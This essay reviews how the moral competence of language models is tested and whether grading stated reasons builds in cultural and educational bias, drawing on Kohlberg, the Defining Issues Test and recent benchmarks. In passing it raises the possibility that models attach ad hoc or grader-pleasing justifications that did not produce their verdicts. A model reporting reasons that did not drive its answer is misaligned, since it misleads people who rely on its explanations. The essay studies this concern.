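# Judging the moral competence of AI by its explanations, and the cultural bias this may carry

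## Verdicts, reasons and what a moral benchmark scores

Researchers test the moral competence of artificial intelligence mostly by putting moral questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and grading their responses. These tests matter because people already take moral advice from chatbots and companies now let models make decisions on people's behalf. Some tests grade only the model's verdict, such as whether an act is wrong or permissible, while others grade the reasons it gives. But people give moral reasons differently depending on their schooling, class and country, so a test that grades reasons may partly measure how much a model sounds like the people who wrote the test.

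A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In one well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the answer key. A score is useful only if it is good evidence about the phenomenon, a property psychologists call construct validity. This is harder to establish for moral competence than for mathematics, where everyone accepts the key, because people disagree about both the right moral answers and what moral competence is. Disputed definitions are also common outside ethics. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, and nearly half of those that defined what they measured relied on a contested definition.

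### One case, two answers

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, the psychologists Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) told adults and children in Brazil and the United States a story in which a car kills a family's dog outside their home. The family have heard that dog tastes good, so they butcher the body, cook it and eat it for dinner.

Suppose an examiner asks whether the family did wrong. The two answers below are constructed for illustration; no person or model gave them. Call the first the norm answer:

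> Yes, it was wrong. You're not supposed to eat your own dog.

And the second the harm answer:

> Yes, it was wrong. The dog was already dead and felt nothing, but the meat may have made the family ill, and the children may suffer later from having eaten an animal they loved. Neighbours who hear of it could be upset too. The only benefit was one meal, which the family could easily have replaced.

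Both answers give the same judgment, or verdict, on whether an act is right, wrong or permissible. They differ in their justification, the reasons a person or model states for that judgment.

### Three things to score

The simplest moral benchmark scores the verdict. The model picks "right" or "wrong", or a point on a scale, and the researcher compares its choice with a key supplied by crowd workers or experts. On such a test the norm answer and the harm answer earn the same mark. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared them with some reference standard. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so researchers cannot measure a model against a crowd's majority view as if it were the truth. In the dog story,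 for example, the verdict in the key depends heavily on whom the researcher asks.

A benchmark can also score the stated reasons, in which case the two answers may well get different marks. In the same survey, 33 papers asked models for justifications and 27 graded the quality of the reasoning.

The third option is to ignore the reasons and change the case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party, whereas telling the lie on a Monday rather than a Tuesday makes no difference. A researcher can alter both kinds of detail and check whether the model's verdicts change when they should and only then. Verdicts often change when they should not. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)"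 and "(B)".

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, built a test on this principle. In one of their three scenarios, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review before it intervenes. The researchers wrote five versions of the text that differed only in wording, and set the damage at five levels, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They looked at whether the model's choice survived rewording, whether it moved in a single direction as the harm grew, and whether it was firm or close to a coin toss. Neither choice earned credit in itself. In further runs, they made one option better in the eyes of every person and authority involved, and checked whether the model took it. None of the nine leading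 models they tested behaved coherently across all three scenarios. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points.

Varying the case also tests a justification without anyone having to grade it. The harm answer mentions illness, the children's distress and the neighbours. If those harms decided the verdict, it should weaken in variants where the meat was safe, the family had no children and nobody ever found out. A model that still condemns the meal just as firmly has given reasons that did not decide its verdict. Under the norm answer, the verdict should not change in those variants, so a model that gives that answer and holds steady has at least been consistent.

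### How graders mark reasons

A computer can check a verdict against an answer key, but a justification needs a reader. Nearly all the papers in the survey that graded reasoning used human readers, either experts or crowd workers, to judge qualities such as coherence and completeness. Raters may also just say whether they agree. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications written by people or language models, guessed the source and reported how much they agreed with each justification. They showed no overall preference for the human ones, though they agreed less with those they believed a machine had written. Raters who grade by agreement use their own moral outlook as the standard, whether or not they notice.

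A rubric sets out the standard for grading an answer as a list of weighted criteria. Experts wrote some 23,000 criteria for the 1,000 moral cases in *MoReBench* (2025). Because people read slowly, researchers often give the rubric to a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model judge receives the answer with a criterion and returns a yes or a no. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, all from 2024 or earlier, 17.1% used model judges for at least part of the scoring and 13.0% used human ratings. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents software for rubric-based grading, describes model judges as the default way to evaluate text at scale.

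Two invented rubrics for the dog story show how much a score depends on the criteria chosen. The first gives three points for naming the people the act could affect, three for considering whether it hurt anyone, and two for explaining how the considerations balance. The harm answer scores eight out of eight and the norm answer scores zero. The second rubric gives one point each for stating the rule that the family broke and for recognising that a household owes something to its own animals. The norm answer earns the first point and arguably the second, while the harm answer, though long, earns neither.

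An experiment on school examinations suggests that graders do poorly when they have no such list and must simply recognise good reasoning. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model judges mark the same answers to twelve open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Lin measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that the choice of judge makes no difference. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer but no criteria. When Lin took away the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.628 and marks rose by about seven points out of 100.

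Lin's experiment used examination questions, so its lesson applies only partly to ethics. The official answer accounted for nearly all of the effect, and a moral dilemma usually has none. A moral grader typically has only criteria, a condition that neither of Lin's two ablations reproduces. The standard then consists entirely of criteria that somebody has to choose.

Philosophers who propose criteria tend to describe a process. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, score five abilities: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and noticing when information is missing. Zhu and Lazar describe a similar process that moves from relevant facts to considerations, weighs them, and ends in a recommendation. Neither list mentions harm, so an answer that weighed the family's duty to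 the dog against the waste of good meat could do well on both.

This matters for the two constructed answers because the harm answer spells out more considerations than the other, and those considerations are harms. A grader might prefer it for either reason, and each preference would need its own defence.

### Performance and competence

Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, by whatever means, while moral competence means producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. The philosopher Joshua May, who had written a paper in *Nature* with Haas and other colleagues on how to test for competence, explained the distinction in roughly these terms to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky, for whom competence was a speaker's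 underlying knowledge of a language and performance was the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Linguists are familiar with speakers who know the grammar but still make mistakes, whereas the worry about language models is mostly the reverse, that they may perform well with little underlying competence.

If condemning the family is appropriate, the two answers perform equally well. The harm answer displays considerations and the norm answer displays none, but that doesn't establish which reflects more moral competence. Competence, as defined, depends on what produced the judgment, which readers can't determine from either text. Someone may condemn the meal because they regard a dog as a member of the household, and still say only that you're not supposed to do it. A model may reach its verdict in some other way and add the talk of illness and neighbours because graders like it.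 The considerations must also be relevant, and if the wrong lies in disrespect to the dog, the harm answer omits the relevant one.

### Kinds of moral talk

The harm answer is an example of harm-centred reasoning, which appeals to harm, rights, fairness or free choice. The anthropologist Richard Shweder called this the ethics of autonomy, and argued that it is only one of three kinds of moral talk, which cultures rely on to different degrees. The ethics of community appeals to duty, role and respect, as in the claim that a family owes its dog better than being eaten. The ethics of divinity appeals to purity, sanctity and the natural order, as in the claim that eating a pet is disgusting and degrades the people who do it.

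Haidt and colleagues sorted people's justifications for their judgments into Shweder's three kinds, but found that they needed a fourth category, the norm statement, especially for their poorer participants. A norm statement justifies a judgment by restating the rule that someone broke, as in "Because it's wrong to eat your dog". They put each justification into only one category and counted any that mentioned harmful consequences as autonomy, so the harm answer counts as autonomy and the norm answer as a norm statement.

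Two abbreviations from psychology recur in this debate. SES, or socioeconomic status, is a measure of social class usually based on schooling, income or occupation. WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, describes the populations that psychologists have studied most. Moral benchmarks also rely mostly on Western ideas. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the theoretical frameworks behind the papers they surveyed came from Western philosophy and psychology. The rare exceptions included one paper that used ancient Sanskrit tales and another that drew on Chinese traditions and present-day norms.

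### The question and the positions on it

Tests of moral competence may give the harm answer a higher mark than the norm answer. If they do, the difference could be a cultural bias or a correct measurement. A swimming test is fair even though it favours people who have had lessons, because lessons make people better swimmers. The higher mark would be a bias if the schooling that teaches people to talk like the harm answer did not improve their moral competence.

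Snoswell and colleagues, among others, want to score reasons. They argue that a verdict alone reveals too little about a model, and that a reasonable agent must be able to justify its verdicts with adequate reasons. Critics reply that this largely rewards education, since the marks go to whoever has learned to argue aloud from harms and rights. A third camp would score only the judgments, preferably over many variants of each case, as Libert and colleagues do. Sceptics doubt that this removes the influence of culture, because somebody still has to write the answer key or decide which changes to a case ought to matter. Libert and colleagues wrote no key, but they did have to assume that a poisoned school is worse than a contained leak. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but people do disagree about whether it matters that the dog a family ate was its own, if the meal hurt nobody.

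## The case for scoring reasons

Much of the recent work in favour of scoring reasons comes from the philosopher Seth Lazar and collaborators, mostly at the Australian National University. Snoswell and colleagues, whose survey is part of that work, want the field to shift from scoring the accuracy of verdicts to scoring the quality of reasoning, though they would still check verdicts loosely. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls and expect a reasonable agent to give adequate reasons, reach verdicts within an acceptable range, treat similar cases alike and make only reasonable mistakes. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 28 measured consistency and only 10 checked whether verdicts fell within an acceptable range.

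Four arguments support the shift, and they do not all call for the same test.

### Right verdicts on the wrong grounds

1. A morally competent model gives appropriate verdicts because of the considerations that matter morally.
2. A model can give the same verdicts on other grounds, for instance because it has learned which answer people usually give.
3. A verdict score is the same either way.
4. So a verdict score cannot establish competence, and a test of competence has to look at reasons.

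Kilov and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as saying that multiplication always makes a number bigger. It would score full marks against a key compiled from popular answers, but nobody would call it good at mathematics.

The last step also assumes that stated reasons are better evidence than verdicts, but a model can imitate reasons too, as Haas and colleagues warned in their *Nature* paper. Snoswell and colleagues, who share this worry, want justifications that really ground the verdict, and they found that none of the 69 papers had checked for this.

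### Questions without an answer key

1. On most complex moral questions, reasonable people disagree about the verdict.
2. Where they do, combining their verdicts does not produce a correct one.
3. People who disagree about a verdict can still agree on whether someone has argued well for it.
4. So on such questions a test should grade the argument, and ask of the verdict only that it be reasonable.

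The second premise rests on a known problem with combining opinions. Suppose three people judge the family that ate its dog. They all agree that the meal was wrong only if the family still owed the dog something after its death and eating it broke that duty. Ana accepts both claims and thinks the meal was wrong. Ben thinks the family owed the dog something, but that eating it broke no duty. Carla thinks nobody owes a dead dog anything, but that if they did, eating it would break that duty. Ben and Carla therefore see nothing wrong with the meal. Each claim has majority support, but the majority rejects the verdict that follows from them. An answer key based on votes on the claims would therefore imply that the meal was wrong, while one based on votes on the verdict would imply that it wasn't.

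The third premise is harder to defend, since people may disagree about good arguments too. Leaving verdicts so free also lets a model pass by arguing well for some unpleasant views. Lazar admits in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the reasonable range includes such views, among them a thoroughgoing libertarianism built on selfish non-interference.

### Conduct in new cases

1. An agent will meet situations that no test contained.
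2. A verdict settles one case, whereas a reason picks out a feature and so implies a verdict wherever that feature turns up.
3. So anyone who needs to predict an agent's conduct should examine its reasons.

Two models might both condemn the dog meal, one because the meat might have been unsafe and the other because the dog belonged to the household. If the family had instead eaten market pork that might not have been fresh, the first model should still object and the second should not. Scoring only their verdicts on the dog meal would miss this difference. Lazar expects it to matter more as AI agents become more capable, because they will face far more situations than any list of rules can cover.

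Predicting a model's behavior from its reasons works only if the model sticks to them. Lazar concedes that current models can easily produce an ad hoc justification for any side of a problem, and regards coherence across cases as the harder and more important test. Lazar and two co-authors tried to measure this coherence. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements each, in which something that clearly matters increases from one rung to the next, and made models choose between each rung and 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose higher rungs more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, scored 10%. The test did not require reading any justifications. The argument from prediction therefore supports reading reasons alongside checks over many cases, but gives little support to grading a single well-written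 answer.

### Advice that people can examine

1. People who act on advice remain responsible for what they do, and they may not share the adviser's values.
2. Reasons allow them to check the advice and reject it, while a bare verdict asks them to trust it.
3. So an adviser that cannot give good reasons is a worse adviser, even if all its verdicts are right.

Snoswell and colleagues follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that people who disagree show respect by justifying themselves to one another. In a case written by Kilov and colleagues, Sakura's sister is in an induced coma on a breathing machine. The doctors think she is unlikely to recover, other patients need the machine, and she left no instructions. If a chatbot only told Sakura to let the doctors switch off the machine, she could follow the advice or ignore it. If it also gave its reasons, she might notice that they didn't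 take into account what her sister would have wanted.

This argument makes explaining part of the adviser's job. Sakura can weigh a model's reasons on their merits, whatever process inside the model produced them, so the argument would hold even if models' explanations turned out to be poor guides to their judgments. That discovery would badly weaken the arguments from competence and prediction. But this argument covers only advisers, and an agent that monitors a factory at night may have nobody to persuade. Libert and colleagues, who otherwise score choices, make a similar companion proposal to test whether a model's justification withstands critical scrutiny.

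### Understanding and skill

Philosophers thought explanation was central to moral competence long before language models existed. Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is. A person can know it on the word of a trusted friend. To understand it, she must be able to follow someone else's explanation, explain the matter in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reason and the reason from the conclusion, and do both again in similar cases. Someone who has only a friend's word that an act toward one dog is wrong can't tell whether the same act toward a stray is wrong too. According to *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Hills thinks a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and does not depend on testimony. A model that had merely absorbed popular verdicts would be in much the same position as the person relying on the friend.

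Julia Annas compares virtue to a practical skill. In *Intelligent Virtue*, which MacIver (2021) quotes on a blog, she writes that the learner needs to "give an account" of what she does. Annas contrasts this with "the non-rational picking up of a knack", which produces only predictable repetition. A learner who understands what she is doing can improve as she meets new challenges.

Both views have critics. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills leaves no room for the importance of first-hand experience. A nurse who has sat with many dying patients may know what to do for the next one but explain it badly. MacIver remarks that Annas's view helps explain why she thinks people with Down's syndrome can't be virtuous. Readers who find that conclusion unacceptable have a reason to doubt that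 virtue requires being able to give an articulate account. Even Lazar allows that someone can be terrible at understanding reasons and still be disposed to do the right thing. Hills and Annas make a good case that explaining is a moral accomplishment, but a weaker case that people who can't explain lack competence.

### Two experiments

Kilov and colleagues built a test on these ideas that scores the five abilities they regard as the parts of moral competence. For the first experiment, they took 12 short vignettes from published collections. Six models responded to them: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Twenty-two members of the public also responded to three vignettes each. For each vignette, the models and the people listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each mattered, recommended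 an action and said what other information would be useful.

The researchers then recruited 590 other people online. Each rater saw five pairs of answers and said which answer in each pair did better on each of the five abilities. From these choices, a Bradley–Terry statistical model estimated a strength for every contestant, with the public's answers fixed at zero. A coefficient of 0.33 means that raters would prefer the AI's answer to the public's about 58% of the time, and one of −0.35 means about 41%.

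The second experiment used 12 new vignettes that hide the relevant facts among irrelevant details. In one, Ethan visits a household that hopes to adopt a cat. The text mentions the warm day, the recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's height, but also three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him to keep quiet about the rest. The same six models, 22 more members of the public and a group of professional philosophers said what he should do next, and answered the other vignettes too. A new group of 586 raters compared their answers.

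The table gives the models that differed significantly from the public.

| Ability | Published vignettes | New vignettes with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting relevant features | GPT-4o +0.33, o1 +0.24, DeepSeek +0.17, Claude +0.14 | Claude −0.35, Gemini −0.21, DeepSeek −0.14 |
| Weighting them | GPT-4o +0.28, o1 +0.25, Claude +0.18 | Claude −0.34, Gemini −0.17 |
| Linking them to reasons | GPT-4o +0.18 | none |
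| Reaching a clear conclusion | Llama +0.20 | none |
| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek +0.22, Llama +0.20, GPT-4o +0.17, Gemini +0.16 | Gemini better |

No model did worse than the public on the published vignettes, but three did worse at spotting the relevant features in the new ones. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard vignettes make models look more competent than they are, because their writers have already picked out what matters.

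The effects are small. For each vignette, the researchers chose one human answer, usually from about five. They looked for answers that named substantive features and were longer than a word or two, and chose the most extensive and persuasive of these. This made the comparison harder for the models than one with a typical answer would have been. Irrelevant detail was also not the only difference between the experiments. The second used new stories that could not have been in the models' training data, and most of its raters were British instead of North American. GPT-4o, which held its own in the second experiment, had rewritten the vignettes to remove morally loaded language.

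Three of the five questions are mostly about noticing which features matter, how much they matter, and what information is missing. The other two, on linking reasons to features and drawing a conclusion, have more to do with composing an argument. The models' losses were all on the questions about noticing. This is some evidence that raters responded to more than polish, because if the models had won the first experiment through fluent prose, they should have won the second the same way. The philosophers' results also suggest this, since philosophers argue professionally, yet raters scored them no higher than the public on any of the five abilities.

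Still, the raters saw only written answers, so good writing could have raised the marks for noticing as well. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced the raters, and Lazar now says that such preferences often depend on length and style. The raters also did not agree very strongly. On average, about 73% of them sided with the majority. The researchers had planned for eight raters per comparison, and eight people tossing coins would produce an average majority of about 64%.

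Newer models may no longer have trouble with irrelevant detail. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,000 generated cases. Each case had a clean version and noisy versions, which added irrelevant details, an unrelated short story or part of someone else's chat. The models listed the morally relevant features, and a program measured how similar in meaning the clean and noisy lists were. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, for lists from unrelated cases. A much smaller, older model fell to around that lower level in several conditions, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

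This method needs no raters, and prose style should affect its scores less. But two lists about the same story will resemble each other even when one omits the most important feature. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues also point out that a model that gave the same generic list every time would score perfectly. Their results are good evidence that noise no longer disrupts strong models, but weaker evidence that those models notice the right things.

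### Repairing the rubric

Defenders of scoring reasons answer the charge of cultural bias by saying that a good reason can come in any idiom, so researchers should fix any rubric that recognises only one. Snoswell and colleagues think there are many good theories of moral reasoning and no definitive way to choose among them, and they want tests that implement a range. Zhu and Lazar, who traced part of the models' low scores on MoReBench to the wording and coverage of its rubrics, ask for rubrics that allow more than one reasonable way to think through a case. They suggest that models could draft such rubrics under human supervision.

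Consider a third constructed answer to the dog story:

> That dog guarded the house and ate from their hands. He was one of their own, and a family that eats him instead of burying him has forgotten what it owes him.

The explanation identifies a relevant feature, the dog's place in the household, connects it to a duty and reaches a conclusion, though it never mentions harm or rights. Giving it no marks would be a flaw in the rubric, which adding one criterion would fix. Similarly, examiners who find that a question is unfair to rural pupils rewrite the question rather than abandon the exam.

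The graders may need scrutiny too. One of the published vignettes that Kilov and colleagues used is about Rajesh, a meat-eating teacher looking for a room among strict vegetarians in northern India. About 2% of the raters in that experiment lived in India, and roughly 60% had at least a bachelor's degree.

None of these repairs would raise the norm answer's score much, because it gives no reason in any vocabulary. Anyone who wants to score reasons has to hold that the answer deserves its low score.

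## The case that scoring reasons rewards education

Critics think the low mark for the answer that appeals to a norm reflects the speaker's education more than her moral competence. They draw on the philosophical claim that people can be good at ethics without being able to explain it. They also point out that psychologists spent decades grading people's moral reasons, and the marks tended to rise with schooling.

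### Ethics as a skill

In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compare ethics to driving and chess. They think people acquire any such skill in five stages. A novice driver follows fixed rules, such as changing gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner also responds to cues that words can't capture, like the sound of a straining engine. A competent driver picks a goal and works out what matters to it. A proficient driver senses at once that the car is going too fast for the bend but still has to decide what to do, while an expert slows down without making a decision.

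In an experiment meant to show how little experts need to reason, the chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers, given as beeps at about one per second, while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan still more than held his own.

Ethics might work the same way. A child who has learned never to lie tells a killer where a friend is hiding, and regrets it terribly. The child then allows lies that prevent serious harm, and later finds exceptions to that rule too. An adult with enough experience lies or tells the truth as the situation requires, without consulting a rule.

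Dreyfus and Dreyfus were criticizing the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who put reasoning from universal principles at the top of moral development. If ethics resembles chess, Kohlberg's order is nearly backwards, because merely competent people work from principles. Asking experts for their principles would also be a mistake. When the psychologist Carol Gilligan questioned people who handled moral problems intuitively, they replied with what Dreyfus and Dreyfus call "tautologies and banalities", such as that they tried to make the world a better place. The norm answer sounds much like these replies.

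The argument depends on ethics being a skill of this kind, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus say so. A driver who misjudges a bend skids, and a chess player who blunders loses, but it is less clear what counts as failure in ethics. They reply that success means doing what accepted ethical experts do and approve. They admit that this definition is circular, but they don't think it is viciously circular.

They also accept that people need principles to justify an action as right, as opposed to simply doing it, and to cope with situations unlike any they have met. Both exceptions matter for AI, because Sakura wants a justification from her chatbot and AI agents will meet situations that nobody foresaw. The skill view is therefore a stronger defense of the nurse who knows what to do but explains it badly than of a chatbot that can't explain its advice.

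### Huckleberry Finn's bad arguments

Nomy Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, discusses Huckleberry Finn, who acts well but explains himself badly. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Everyone Huck knows would call this stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and Huck agrees. He concludes that he ought to turn Jim in, but can't do it when the chance comes. He blames his own weakness and decides to remain a bad boy.

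Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for a right action if they do it for the reasons that make it right, even if they don't know that those are the reasons. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has spent so much time with Jim that he has come to see him as a person like himself, and this stops him from turning Jim in. Arpaly thinks such cases are common, and gives the example of a student who preaches selfishness with a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* in hand, then loses sleep helping classmates. We usually regard such people as good but "incompetent abstract thinkers".

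The philosopher Jonathan Bennett instead thinks Huck is merely soft-hearted and can't bear to see a man in chains, in which case Huck does the right thing more or less by accident. Arpaly accepts that some versions of Huck would deserve no praise. But one version who does deserve it would be enough to show that someone can respond to moral reasons while sincerely stating the wrong ones.

A grader who read Huck's deliberations would give him a poor mark for moral competence, though he has it. He argues explicitly from property rights and from the fact that Miss Watson never harmed him. This reasoning centres on harm, yet it supports the wrong verdict. Huck's case is also a problem for Dreyfus and Dreyfus, because the people his town accepted as ethical experts would have sent Jim back.

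One of Arpaly's examples supports scoring reasons. Ron, an extremist, believes that killing is wrong only if the victim is Jewish. He would like to kill Tamara but spares her because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He would pass a test that scored only his verdicts, but an examiner who asked for his reasons would immediately see what was wrong with them. Defenders of scoring reasons are therefore right that reasons matter to competence, but the reasons that matter are the ones that move a person. A test based on stated reasons works for Ron, who can state the reasons that move him, but fails for Huck, who can't.

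### Kohlberg's interview

Psychologists were scoring people's moral reasons long before anyone tested a chatbot's. Kohlberg began in the 1950s by presenting dilemmas to 84 adolescent boys. In the best known, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that would save his wife and has to decide whether to steal it. In what became the Moral Judgment Interview, an interviewer asks what Heinz should do and why, then asks follow-up questions. A scorer assigns the reasons to one of six stages. The verdict doesn't determine the stage, so a person can score high or low whether or not they think Heinz should steal the drug.

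The table follows the stage definitions in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* (Snarey and Samuelson, 2014). The answers about Heinz are invented.

| Stage | What makes an act right | An answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying rules and avoiding punishment | "He shouldn't. Stealing isn't allowed and he'd go to prison." |
| 2 | Serving one's own needs, often through a fair deal | "He should, if he needs his wife at home." |
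| 3 | Living up to what people close to you expect | "He should. A good husband would." |
| 4 | Doing one's duty and keeping society going | "He shouldn't. Laws can't bend for everyone in trouble." |
| 5 | Respecting rights that come before any society's rules | "He should. Her right to live outranks the druggist's property." |
| 6 | Following universal principles of human dignity | "He should, and he should do the same for a stranger." |

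Kohlberg called the first two stages pre-conventional, the middle two conventional and the last two post-conventional, or principled.

The norm answer about the dog would probably score at Stage 1, where people treat moral judgments as self-evident and offer little beyond a label. The answer about the dog that guarded the house appeals to loyalty and to what a household owes its members, which is typical of Stage 3. An interviewer would have asked both speakers for more before scoring them. Still, two of Shweder's three kinds of moral talk start at a disadvantage, because the stages of role and duty rank below the stages of rights by definition, and the ethics of divinity has no stage of its own. The harm answer wouldn't clearly score highest either, because it lists consequences without mentioning a right or a principle, and Kohlberg's scale favoured harm-centred reasoning mostly in the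 form of rights and justice.

Gilligan criticized Kohlberg's scale for treating a different approach to ethics as an immature one. Men whom Kohlberg rated as mature tended to answer the Heinz dilemma by saying that life is a more basic right than property. A girl called Amy saw the dilemma as a story about relationships. She thought about the wife's continuing need for her husband, wanted a solution that kept everyone on good terms with the druggist, and expected people to find one by talking. Amy gave plenty of reasons, so her low score did not come from an inability to explain herself.

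Kohlberg's own followers raised another criticism. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) noted that the people Kohlberg interviewed sounded like John Rawls, while the people Gilligan interviewed sounded like feminists. Other researchers' subjects said that they didn't deliberate about their moral actions at all. If the interviews drew out people's real reasons, the answers ought to depend less on who was asking. Snoswell and colleagues also take their idea of a reasonable agent from Rawls. That doesn't make the idea wrong, but examiners who share the philosophy behind their scoring guide will find it hard to notice what the guide leaves out.

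### Who reached the upper stages

Kohlberg believed that people everywhere pass through the same stages in the same order. John Snarey tested this in a 1985 review of the cross-cultural studies. According to a later summary by Snarey and Samuelson, he found the first four stages in virtually every cultural group, and principled reasoning to some degree in all complex societies with elaborate systems of education, including India, Japan and Taiwan.

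Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981) concluded from several non-Western studies that traditional adults in small peasant or tribal communities don't reach Stages 5 and 6. Stage 4 did not appear as anyone's dominant stage there either. If the scale measures moral maturity, then these communities have no fully mature adults.

A less insulting explanation is that people who settle disputes among neighbours they have known all their lives may seldom need Stage 4 or Stage 5 reasoning. Stage 4 is about keeping laws and institutions working, and Stage 5 is about what any society must guarantee its members. Rest and colleagues concede that Kohlberg's theory is less useful for "micromorality", or how people treat each other face to face, than for "macromorality", the formal structure of society. The dog story and Sakura's decision about her sister are mostly micromoral, as is much of what people ask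 chatbots.

The scoring manual also missed some principled reasoning. Snarey and Samuelson write that research among non-Western groups, and among Americans without European ancestry, found genuine ethical principles that neither Kohlberg's theory nor the manual covered. Suppose a villager answers that the neighbours are to blame, because nobody should have let Heinz get to the point of stealing. This answer relies on a general principle of shared responsibility, but it doesn't rank life against property, as Kohlberg's mature men did. A scorer looking for that ranking could easily mistake the answer for a conventional remark about community.

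None of this refuted Kohlberg's sequence. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, judged that the criteria for a strict stage model hold across cultures. Snarey and Samuelson also think the order of the stages is the same across diverse cultures. People can accept that and still doubt that moral development ends only at the top of the scale.

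### A test that requires no explanation

James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s as an alternative to the interview. Respondents first say what the person in a dilemma should do. They then read 12 considerations that might bear on the decision and rank the four that mattered most to them. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a modern example in which a programmer called Timmy finds a bug in a working system and must choose between fixing it and going to a friend's wedding. One consideration is whether Timmy will lose his job if he doesn't fix the bug. Another is whether he should act on his conscience and his loyalty to his friend.

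Each statement belongs to a stage. The usual score, the P score, is the percentage of ranking points that go to principled statements, with four points for the first choice, three for the second, two for the third and one for the fourth. Someone who ranked conventional statements first and third and principled ones second and fourth would give principled statements four of the ten points on that dilemma, for a P score of 40. If three of the 12 statements were principled, ranking them at random would give an average P score of 25.

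Kohlberg called the method "quick and dirty" and joked that it reminded him of alchemy. But Rest and colleagues used it because they thought people can report the results of their thinking much better than the process behind it. In one experiment they cite, people saw irregular polygons too briefly to recognise them later, yet preferred those shapes to new ones and couldn't explain why. Rest and colleagues also note that picking your old telephone number from a list is easier than recalling it.

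According to Narvaez and Bock (2002), Kohlberg's interview finds little reasoning at Stage 5 and almost none at Stage 6, the top two stages of his scale, while the Defining Issues Test finds principled reasoning widely. They attribute the gap to the interview requiring people to put their own perspective into words. The newer test could also be too generous, because some people may choose statements they wouldn't have thought of. Even so, many people recognise reasons they can't produce, and the interview gave them no credit for that.

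Schooling still influenced scores when people no longer had to talk. Rest, Thoma and Narvaez count it in the test's favour that scores differ between groups of different age and education. They have some reason to, since a test of moral development that couldn't distinguish schoolchildren from doctoral students would look broken. But critics cite the same pattern as evidence of bias. To settle the matter, researchers would need a measure of moral competence that doesn't consist of endorsing the right reasons.

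Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?*, proposed that much of what the test measures is verbal ability. In two studies, they gave it to adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability, who outscored both their average peers and college freshmen four or five years older. Superior verbal ability, rather than the other psychological variables in the studies, appeared to account for their lead. Sanders and colleagues found no support for the idea that the test measures something distinct from verbal ability.

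Stephen Thoma and other defenders replied in 1999 that the scores still carry information after researchers allow for verbal ability. Suppose, for example, that P scores correlate at 0.4 with both support for civil liberties and vocabulary, and that vocabulary correlates at 0.3 with support for civil liberties. Holding vocabulary constant would lower the correlation between P scores and support for civil liberties only to 0.32, so the test would measure more than vocabulary, but people with small vocabularies would still score lower on average. Showing that the test adds information therefore answers the charge that it is only a verbal test, but doesn't show that it treats less verbal people fairly.

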